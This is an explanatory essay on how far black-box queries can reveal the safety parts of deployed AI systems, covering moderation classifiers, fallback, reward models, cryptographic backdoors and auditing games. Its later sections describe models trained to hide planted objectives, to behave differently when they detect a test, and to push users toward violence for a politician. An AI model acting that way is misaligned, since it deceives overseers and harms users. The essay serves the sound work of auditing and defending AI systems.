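# What black-box access to AI systems reveals and conceals about safety-relevant internal components

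## The parts of a deployed AI system and the kinds of access to it

Black-box access to an AI system is the ability only to send it inputs and read its outputs. Anyone who uses a chatbot has it, as do most of the outsiders who test commercial AI for safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The developer can also inspect the network's weights (the numbers set by training), the training data, the standing instructions and the filters. Some of these parts exist mainly to prevent harm, but an outsider must infer from the system's replies alone whether they work or are even present.

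Those replies come from a deployed system, which consists of the model (the trained network) and everything the provider puts around it when serving users. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that modern systems usually contain several models inside a longer pipeline. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole system.

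Published safety scores make that mistake easy. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 with a safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For its tests with difficult prompts, OpenAI ran the model without system-level safeguards to check the model's own behaviour. A ChatGPT user who repeated the tests would be measuring the combined behaviour of the same model and its safeguards.

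### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, how chemists isolated the component of snake venom that led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. The question is about textbook history, but it is also about purifying a toxin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses captopril as an example of how hard it is to tell good uses of biology from bad ones. Whether the student's question would trigger a safeguard depends on the thresholds in place that day, but it could take the following path.

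Before the model receives the question, the app puts a system prompt in front of it. This contains standing instructions from the provider or the company that built the product, and the user usually does not see it. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its chat apps, but the programmer Simon Willison found that the published text omits the descriptions of the tools the model can use. When he asked Claude about the rest, it listed further blocks that the app adds depending on the features in use, such as memory and web search, though the model's own account may be inaccurate. A system prompt can also forbid things outright. For example, Willison noticed a new paragraph in the Fable 5.1 prompt that rules out guidance on making or distributing illegal substances. A model could apply this rule too broadly and extend it to snake venom, which is not an illegal substance.

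The next part is the moderation layer, a set of separate classifiers or rules that inspect inputs or outputs and can block, replace or redirect them. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. The student's uploaded lecture notes could therefore trigger one. Anthropic describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems trained on examples that follow a written list of allowed and safeguarded content. It also builds in a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. When Fable 5 launched, the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026 and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own tests.

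*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes one design for such a layer. A linear probe first scores every exchange. The probe takes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network already computes as it processes text, multiplies them by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability of harm. If the score is high, the exchange goes to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The first stage can flag exchanges more freely because a flag leads to this second check, not to a refusal. In a trial on production traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Because the probe uses the model's own activations, the safety layer is not fully separate from the model. OpenAI also uses activation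 classifiers, as described in its *Path to Astra* (2026).

If the input classifier flags a request, the system determines which model answers it, if any. Fallback means sending the request to a different model from the one the user selected. In its apps, Anthropic currently sends flagged biology requests from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model produced it. The Opus models have their own safety systems, which can still block the request.

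Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface (the API) have to turn on fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without it, a blocked request returns an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal" and a policy category, though the category can be empty. With server-side fallback on, the response names the model that answered and marks the handover. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model without a handover marker, so the developer has to check the model's name and the usage record instead. A company that builds a chatbot on the API is not obliged to pass any of this on to its users.

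The model that receives the question then reasons about it. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its final answer, and providers often hide or summarise it. Anthropic offers developers a summary and uses a classifier to block requests to reproduce the reasoning in the reply. Such a request can appear in a system prompt or a tool description, so a user can get a refusal because of text someone else wrote. OpenAI has classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. A ChatGPT user may be asked to review the action, but on the API the task just stops.

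The model then answers or declines in its own words. Even at this stage, two people can send the same prompt to the same weights and get different replies. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it has assessed as higher risk.

Moderation continues while the model generates its reply. Cunningham and colleagues check the output in batches as it is produced, always together with the question, because coded language that looks innocent alone is easier to recognise beside the request. A reply can therefore stop partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard such a fragment, but if fallback is on and the reply is streaming, the second model continues from the partial text, so one reply comes from two models. Other checks run after the conversation. OpenAI lists this offline detection as a further layer, in addition to the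 model's refusals and the live classifiers.

The provider decides how much of this leaves a visible trace. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against certain work on building rival AI models, and designed it so that users would not notice. Its methods included modified prompts and steering vectors (changes to the activations that push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction), according to the system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic and, after criticism, told Fortune (2026) that it would make it visible. The case also shows the difference between a model and a deployed system. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses it to argue that training targets alone cannot guarantee what users get.

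### What training has already decided

Pretraining shaped much of the student's reply months before the student asked the question. In this stage, a network learns to predict text from very large corpora, whose contents limit what it can learn. Developers filter these corpora. OpenAI, for example, excludes child sexual abuse material from its training data, and it also filtered Astra's data to reduce personal information (OpenAI, 2025).

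Post-training follows pretraining and teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse requests and behave in set ways. For biology, OpenAI used synthetic conversations, production data and mixtures of the two, starting from threat scenarios. Post-training can change a model's behavior a lot. On OpenAI's set of attempts to talk the model into disallowed hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI links the gain to new training techniques.

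A good deal of post-training runs on scores, and a reward model is one way to produce them. In the common recipe, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a network to give each answer a single number *r*, chosen so that the difference between two numbers predicts the human choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A explains the history of captopril and answer B declines. The formula predicts that people prefer A about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher, and about 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. The developer then has the language model write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version. Developers can also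 use fixed rules or another language model as the grader, alone or in combination.

The reward model is normally not used after training, so it plays no part in the student's conversation and no query reaches it. But if it scored cautious answers slightly too high whenever a toxin came up, the trained model may have learned the same bias.

The table sets these parts side by side.

| Part | What it does for safety | Training or serving | Trace a user sees |
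|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Limits what the model can know, if the developer filters out harmful material | Training | None directly; perhaps gaps in knowledge |
| Post-training | Teaches the model what to refuse and how | Training | The wording and pattern of its refusals |
| Reward model | Scores answers and so decides which habits training strengthens | Training; normally absent in serving | None directly |
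| System prompt | Adds rules for a particular product | Serving | Usually none, unless the provider publishes it |
| Stricter boundary for some accounts | Makes the model refuse more when a user looks risky | Training creates it, serving switches it on | Refusals that other users do not get |
| Input classifier | Catches risky requests and risky material in files or search results | Serving | A notice, a paused conversation or a stop reason, if the product shows one |
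| Fallback | Gives a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model | Serving | A notice and the other model's name, if the product shows them |
| Chain of thought and its monitors | Lets the model apply policies before it answers; lets monitors catch unauthorised actions | Serving | A summary or nothing; sometimes a stopped task |
| Output classifier | Stops a harmful answer while the model is producing it | Serving | A reply that breaks off or disappears |
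| Offline detection | Finds abuse after the conversation | After serving | None at the time; possibly a ban later |

### Four kinds of access

The access a developer grants determines how many rows of that table an outsider can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the source of the usual terms for kinds of access. It takes three from security and software testing and adds two of its own. The paper argues that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

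Black-box access lets people design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. They can run a test set, or write jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round the safeguards) by hand and see which ones work.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model uses to choose its next word. An auditor can use those probabilities to guide an attack. A small change to the prompt may make the words of a refusal less likely even if the visible refusal stays the same, and the auditor then knows to try further changes of that kind.

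White-box access is full access to a model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output). It also includes the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Auditors use fine-tuning to test whether a dangerous ability has been removed or only suppressed, since training on a few new examples can bring a suppressed ability back.

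Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including methods, code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and results of internal tests. An auditor with this access can search the training data. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and abusive content that others had overlooked.

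Black-box, grey-box and white-box access are successive levels, each of which includes the techniques of the one before. Outside-the-box access, a term introduced by Casper and colleagues, is separate from these levels. In their scheme, someone with only documents cannot query the system, and someone with only the weights cannot evaluate the training data. They also introduced the term "de facto white-box" access for a form of grey-box access that is close to white-box, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. Later proposals and laws define some of these categories differently.

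According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams normally have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers, civil society and users normally have black-box access.

### The refused request

The student is in that last group. Suppose the captopril question went in through a study app that some other company built on Anthropic's API, and all that came back was a line saying that the app could not help. Any of these parts could have caused it:

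- the provider's system prompt, if the model stretched a rule about illegal substances to cover venom;
- the app company's own prompt, which may forbid medical topics or contain a phrase that trips the check on reasoning requests;
- the input classifier, reacting to the question or to something in the lecture notes;
- a stricter boundary for the account, of the kind OpenAI uses with Astra;
- the fallback model, if the first model's classifier passed the question on and the second model or its classifiers turned it down;
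- a monitor that stopped the task because of something in the hidden reasoning;
- the output classifier, if it cut off an answer already under way and the app threw the fragment away;
- post-training that contained too few harmless questions about toxins;
- a reward model that scored caution above help on this subject;
- pretraining data so thoroughly filtered that the model declined for lack of knowledge.

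## What queries can and cannot settle in principle

Even if the student sent the study app every possible question and recorded every reply, the replies would not establish which part of the system turned down the captopril question, because different sets of parts can produce exactly the same replies.

### Same replies, different parts

A deployed system is a composition of functions: each part works on what an earlier part hands it. In a simplified version, x is the user's message, s the system prompt and m the model. The input classifier i returns 1 if it flags the message and 0 if it does not, and the output classifier o does the same for a draft answer. The function f is whatever the system sends back after a flag, such as a stock refusal or a fallback model's answer. The user receives F(x):

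- F(x) = f(x), if i(x) = 1 or o(x, m(s, x)) = 1
- F(x) = m(s, x), otherwise

Black-box access gives someone values of F and nothing else.

Suppose two study apps refuse the same questions by different means. The developer of app A trained its model to refuse questions about purifying toxins and added no classifiers. App B uses a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Its input classifier flags exactly the questions that A's model refuses and returns the same refusal sentence. The two models answer everything else alike. Every message therefore gets the same reply from both apps or, since models pick their words partly at random, the same replies with the same probabilities. The hypotheses that an app is built like A or like B are then observationally equivalent, which means that they predict the same data, so collecting more replies cannot favour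 one over the other.

The difference appears when somebody changes a part.

| Change | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| The company switches off all classifiers | Nothing changes | The app explains how to purify toxins |
| The company swaps in a helpful-only model | The app explains how to purify toxins | Nothing changes |
| Someone steals the model's weights | The thief has a model that refuses, at least until they fine-tune it | The thief has a model that answers |

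Observational equivalence does not undermine claims about outputs. If app B refused 40 questions out of 40, that is true whatever the reason. If it once gave a working recipe for a toxin, the whole system is capable of doing so, whichever part failed. But the equivalence does undermine claims about causes ("the model has learned not to help with this") and claims about what would happen after a change ("it would be safe to offer this model without the filter"). Queries also cannot reveal a part that never acts, because an app with an output classifier that has nothing to block gives the same replies as an app without one.

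The example is contrived, because a real classifier and a real model would rarely refuse exactly the same requests. An outsider can sometimes tell their refusals apart by differences in wording, speed and mistakes, but this requires assumptions about how each part behaves that the replies alone do not supply.

### Agreement on the test is enough

An evaluator cannot send a system every possible message, so two systems will look the same if they agree on the messages in the test, which is far easier than agreeing on all messages. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this problem as a theorem. It assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour on a finite set of interactions, that the system can react to signs that it is being tested, and that two possible systems behave identically within the test but differently outside it. Under these assumptions, no procedure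 based on the test results can tell which of the two systems the evaluator has.

The proof is short and close to a restatement of those assumptions, so its importance depends on whether such pairs of systems exist. Santos-Grueiro built one half of a pair by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with ordinary supervised training. The model complied when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently in equivalent contexts without them. Deliberately training one small model this way shows that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

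He also gives a toy example in which an agent has to cross a grid with lava on it. The bridge over the lava has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. Three different agents can all score perfectly in the test. One avoids lava because it is lava. Another follows the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third tries to save steps, uses the guardrails as a sign that it is in a test, and cuts through the lava when they are missing.

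The same paper limits how far behaviour can shift between test and deployment. The limit depends on I, the mutual information between the test-or-deployment status and the signals the system receives, which measures how well those signals distinguish the two. If test and deployment are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any given kind of reply can differ between them by at most √(2I). When I is 0.02 (in natural units), the gap is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. When the test is perfectly recognisable, I is about 0.69 and the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Making test queries look like ordinary traffic therefore helps an evaluator a lot. Measuring I for a real system is hard, though, because the evaluator would have to know which signals the system can pick up.

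### Three thousand clean queries

Set aside any reaction to being tested, and there is still the question of how many queries it takes to rule out a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p on each query, and the queries are independent, then the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

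The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for early clinical trials, which gives a slightly tighter bound for small samples. If none of 20 patients has a complication, the exact upper bound is 13.9%, while the rule gives 15%.

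An evaluator who sends 3,000 queries and sees no failure can exclude, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the query volume by the failure probability. At 0.1%, a billion uses would produce a million failures. The true rate could still be zero, but the evaluator cannot tell from this test whether it is zero or 0.1%. To lower the upper bound to a thousand failures in a billion uses, the evaluator would need three million queries without a failure.

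The total also depends on what counts as a failure. The stress-testing paper compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful replies, with broader ones that also count other failures to refuse and incoherent text. The choice of definition could change which of two open models looks safer, because GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its replies, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%.

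Safety benchmarks are quite informative about common harms but nearly useless for certifying the absence of very rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test with no harmful responses should shift an evaluator's odds between two possible harm rates, one half the other. On a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, such a result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, which is strong evidence, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur also calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response could not double the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

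All these figures assume that the evaluator draws queries independently from the distribution that matters. Three thousand English chemistry questions answered without a failure put no bound on failures in Welsh, or on failures when an expert spends a week looking for a jailbreak. Safeguards around a model can also make the sample unrepresentative. Because a flagged conversation on Anthropic's API can stay with the fallback model, an evaluator who puts many test questions into one conversation could measure mostly that model. Thousands of dangerous questions from one account might also trigger OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary, and the resulting bound would then apply to suspicious accounts rather than the other accounts the evaluator was worried about.

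Carefully chosen queries can be much more informative than randomly sampled ones. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones. One failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9. That is about as much as 4,400 harmless responses on a passive benchmark where unsafe systems respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against safe systems, its failure would be much weaker evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative. Estimating the real ones requires running the campaign on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, which is one reason researchers plant hidden objectives in models.

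Other researchers try to get past the limit by extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query is to elicit a behaviour and uses the highest of these probabilities to predict what happens with many more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. Such extrapolation works if untested queries follow the same pattern as tested ones, but a deliberately hidden failure need not follow that pattern.

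### A backdoor that no feasible search finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case of such a failure. A backdoor here is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a classifier's output by slightly changing the input. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company dishonestly sells customers advice on which insignificant digits of the requested amount to change so that the model always approves the loan.

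The construction uses digital signatures, which also let computers verify that a software update comes from its maker. The owner of a secret key can compute a valid signature for any message. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but producing a new valid one without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The dishonest trainer takes an ordinary classifier and adds a check that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. On nearly all inputs the signature is invalid, and the model returns the original classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, the check changes the answer to whatever the trainer wants.

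An auditor would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor by queries. If the best available method is to guess among 2^128 possibilities, an auditor who had sent a billion queries per second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of success by now. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the honest one by queries. Even someone who can query both versions cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ.

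The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the auditor has limited computing power, since an unlimited one could try every input, and that the trainer is malicious. The theorem is no reason to suspect any particular developer, and it does not suggest that such backdoors arise by accident. It concerns classifiers, so among the parts of a chatbot it applies most directly to the moderation classifiers. Whoever trains one could in principle keep a secret way to get any request past it.

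The sampling bound is still correct for a system like this. Random users will practically never submit a valid signature by chance, so the failure rate over ordinary traffic is close to zero, which is consistent with the clean queries, but a person with the key can trigger the failure every time.

Access to the weights would help only partly. In the signature construction, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check, so an auditor who reads the network might notice it, but the auditor still could not feasibly produce an input that triggers the backdoor. The paper proves that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone with the complete network and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of network that use random features, and only under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either, because any network has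 an equivalent version that further gradient training leaves unchanged.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the threat is narrower when an attacker cannot edit the network and can only add mislabelled examples to its training data. For the backdoor to work, the network must learn from those examples, through ordinary training, which inputs should trigger it. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules with secret keys. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for a rule built on a hard cryptographic problem.

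This is good news about poisoned data, but it does little for an outsider who can only query the model. Kaneko's defender has the full weights and, more importantly, a representative set of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. As the paper notes, white-box access does not provide that set. Kaneko's result also does not cover a developer who controls the whole training process and can write a key directly into the weights.

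### Why replies do not reveal the reward model

Queries cannot reach the reward model itself, and the responses a model tends to give are not enough to work out what its developer rewarded. A short derivation shows what other information is needed.

Take one prompt and its possible answers y. Before reward training, a reference model gives each answer the probability π₀(y). Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average reward r(y) without moving too far from the reference. The quantity to maximise is

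Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The second sum measures the distance from the reference model, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises it. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers A and B, Z cancels:

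r(A) − r(B) = β · [ln(π(A)/π(B)) − ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B))]

An outsider can estimate π(A)/π(B) by asking the same question many times. They do not see the reference model.

Suppose the final model gives answer A, which explains how chemists isolated the captopril peptide, 80% of the time and gives refusal B 20% of the time. If the reference model was evenly split, the reward for explaining was higher by β · ln 4, or 1.39β. If the reference model already explained 80% of the time, the reward difference was zero and training did not change how often the model explains. If the reference model explained 95% of the time, the difference was −1.56β, so the reward model favoured refusing and training made the model explain less often. The final model's replies are therefore consistent with a reward for answering, no preference, or a reward for caution.

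Knowing the reference model would determine the reward difference only up to the factor β, which the developer chooses. Even someone who knew β could not tell from the probabilities whether the reward model scored answers about toxins lower overall than answers about cookery, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing in the final model. All of this assumes that training reached the optimum and that the student sees the model's own probabilities, but a moderation layer may have removed some answers.

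Samples from the reference model, the earlier baseline, make it possible to reconstruct the reward to some extent. The usual approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *IR³* (2026) does this by training a network to pick the aligned model's response out of a set in which all the others come from the reference model. The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can still lead to the same policy.

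Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to reconstruct a reward they already knew, so that they could check the result. They used a reward based on a toxicity classifier to train two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic. To recover that reward, they treated non-toxic outputs from the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs from before the training as bad ones. They then trained a single linear layer on top of the base model's internal representations to score the good examples higher.

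The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. They were also usable for training. When the researchers trained the small model afresh with its recovered reward, its probability of toxic output on a standard test fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% achieved with the original reward. For the larger model, both rewards barely changed this probability.

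It is less clear whether the method found the original reward. Joselowitz and colleagues picked out eight reward models from successive stages of one training run. All eight performed well, but they scored text quite differently. Some punished toxic text heavily, and others mainly rewarded clean text. The paper presents this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the versions, but it is hardly a strength for an auditor who wants to know what the developer actually rewarded. The recovered rewards also did slightly better than the original on the toxicity labels, which suggests that they had learned the general idea of toxicity and not the original's particular mistakes, which a safety auditor would be looking for.

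The set-up was also far from black-box access. The researchers had the base model's hidden states and outputs from before the reward training, and they knew the reward was about toxicity. For a closed model, they suggest choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, which helps an auditor test a suspicion but is little use for finding a quirk nobody has thought of.

### Is black-box auditing fine?

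Casper and colleagues write that black-box access prevents auditors from separately studying a system's components, such as input and output filters. Engineers normally find the faulty part and repair it. With queries alone, the main remedy is to train the system on the examples it got wrong, which can leave the underlying problem in place.

They also argue that black-box results can mislead. The auditor's choice of queries biases the result, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test can fix only the answers to the test cases. Asking the system to explain itself does not help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their decisions. No finite number of queries can give a guarantee without further assumptions.

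Sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, has been used to illustrate what access to a model's internals could add. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot treats conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for differences. With access to the activations, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier can find one, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than any number of even-handed replies. The example works in principle, but a capable model will probably represent politics that a user has just stated, so auditors are unlikely to get this negative result often.

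Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, responds to each of the paper's five objections to black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). She agrees that such audits cannot separate components but denies that this is a flaw. In her view, an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong, for example whether an algorithm treats black patients badly, and leave finding the cause to the people who fix it. She argues that someone who did both would have a conflict of interest. She calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and the reasoning inside the system does not matter to her as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of tests.

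Much of this dispute disappears once it is clear whether the auditor is asking about outcomes or causes. An auditor might ask whether the study app refused harmless questions about toxins more often last month than other harmless chemistry questions. This is a question about outcomes, and O'Neil is right that the auditor can answer it without knowing whether a filter, a system prompt or the model was responsible. The two study apps from earlier would rightly get the same result. Whether the model would be safe to release without its filter is a question about causes, and here Casper and colleagues are right. The two apps need opposite verdicts, but the auditor cannot determine which app is which from any set of replies.

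But O'Neil's practice relies on more than queries. When she audits a company, she uses all the historical data she can get, sometimes at a regulator's insistence, to see how the system treated actual people. This answers several of the paper's objections. The records come from real use, so the auditor does not have to guess which inputs matter, and the company could not have tuned past decisions to a test that did not yet exist. But someone with only black-box access has no such records, so O'Neil's reply is a better defence of auditing by outcomes than of auditing by queries.

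Her word "consistently" also hides a difficulty, because whether a system will keep passing depends on whether its parts stay the same. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, for example, a July audit of how often Fable 5 handed over harmless biology questions would have gone out of date, even if the model itself hadn't changed. An auditor who knew that the classifier caused most of the handovers would have known to repeat the audit after the retraining, while one who knew only the July rate would have had to keep sampling to notice the change. That delay matters little for refused homework questions, but for a harm as rare and severe as help with a biological weapon, the first recorded failure may already be the disaster.

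## Experiments with models given a hidden objective

An auditor who questions a deployed system and finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether there was anything to find. The developer may not know either, if the flaw arose by accident during training. Some researchers therefore plant a flaw themselves and have others look for it, in what they call an auditing game. A red team trains a known flaw into a model and usually trains the model not to admit it. A blue team then receives the model and a fixed set of tools and has to work out what is wrong. Researchers call the modified model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

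The red team knows what it hid in the model, so someone can check the blue team's report against it. Over enough games, these checks show how often a method finds a fault that is there and, if some of the models are harmless, how often it raises a false alarm. Kaur's calculation about attack campaigns depended on two rates of this kind, which Kaur had to assume. Nobody can calculate them for a deployed system, because there is no known correct answer to check a report against.

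### A model that played to its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the game that later ones build on in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the red team gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, including that they score recipes higher when chocolate is an ingredient, however unsuitable, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide these biases.

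*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. The fourth team had only API access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team did not have.

*Split Personality Training* (2026), which describes a Llama-based model of this type, points to two features that make such a model hard to audit from its replies. The model never admits to the behaviour when asked, because its training covered that question. The reward-model biases are also fictional. People know that real reward models sometimes favour length, so an auditor can check for padding, but no one has a reason to check for chocolate in recipes. Even an auditor who noticed the chocolate would have to infer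 the aim behind it, and replies alone do not identify what training rewarded.

The contribution of the weights is harder to determine because the losing team, which had only API access, lacked both the weights and the training data. In describing the winning teams, DeepMind emphasizes the data, while *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label.

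Training data can state a model's flaw in plain words, so an auditor who finds the right document only has to read it. But much of the answer can also be found in the model itself. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next words and lists the words that stand out. For the model with the 52 beliefs, the list included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and several of the top entries were "AI", which fits the common theme of AI reward models. The method needed no training data, but it did need a second version of the model and the word scores of both, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial system. The researchers also knew the biases when they matched words to them, whereas a real auditor would have to guess which entries mattered. To measure how much each kind of access contributes, an experiment would have to change one kind at a time. *Audits Need Access,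 Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this, though not yet for weights or training data.

### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models a secret loyalty, meaning that the models covertly advanced the interests of a particular person or group, in this case one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

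The researchers built the loyalty into three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. It appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the user did not hold such views, and at most one in 100 when the conversation was about a different politician.

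The models hardly changed on everyday chats. The researchers measured the average difference between the original and trained models' next-word probabilities, using the same kind of distance as the penalty in reward training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.0043 natural units per token (a word or part of a word). Someone with both models and their probabilities would need about 700 tokens of the original model's text, roughly a page, before the evidence favoured the right model by 20 to 1 (ln 20 / 0.0043 ≈ 700). The change is therefore detectable in principle, but a person with a chat window has neither the original model nor the probabilities. Even with both, the page would show only that someone had trained the model further.

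Lamerton and Roger then tested how much an auditor needs to know beforehand. They wrote prompts for five levels of knowledge and used five black-box techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's reply for it. These techniques are static, meaning the prompts are fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model's replies.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection with static techniques |
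|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician who benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | All of the above | Reported separately, since the auditor is only checking a known answer |

Each percentage is based on 30 replies per technique and model, so the best result, 17%, is five replies. By the rule of three, zero detections in 30 replies is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%. The zeros are more convincing together, because they hold for every model and technique at three levels, but each set of 30 replies came from ten prompts sampled three times, so the replies are not independent.

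Level 3 is the most informative row, I would have expected knowledge of the trigger to help.

An auditor at that level knew what kind of user triggers the loyalty but not whom the loyalty serves, and still found nothing. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each candidate politician with each plausible trigger, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 100 politicians, 50 triggers and 20 conversations per pair, the audit would need 100,000.

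Petri, an adaptive tool, did not do much better. It is an open-source AI agent that holds long conversations with a model and grades them for worrying behaviour. At the first four levels, it gave trained and untrained models largely the same grades. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. However, they also found loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations with the smallest untrained model, so even a positive result needs to be compared with results from untrained models.

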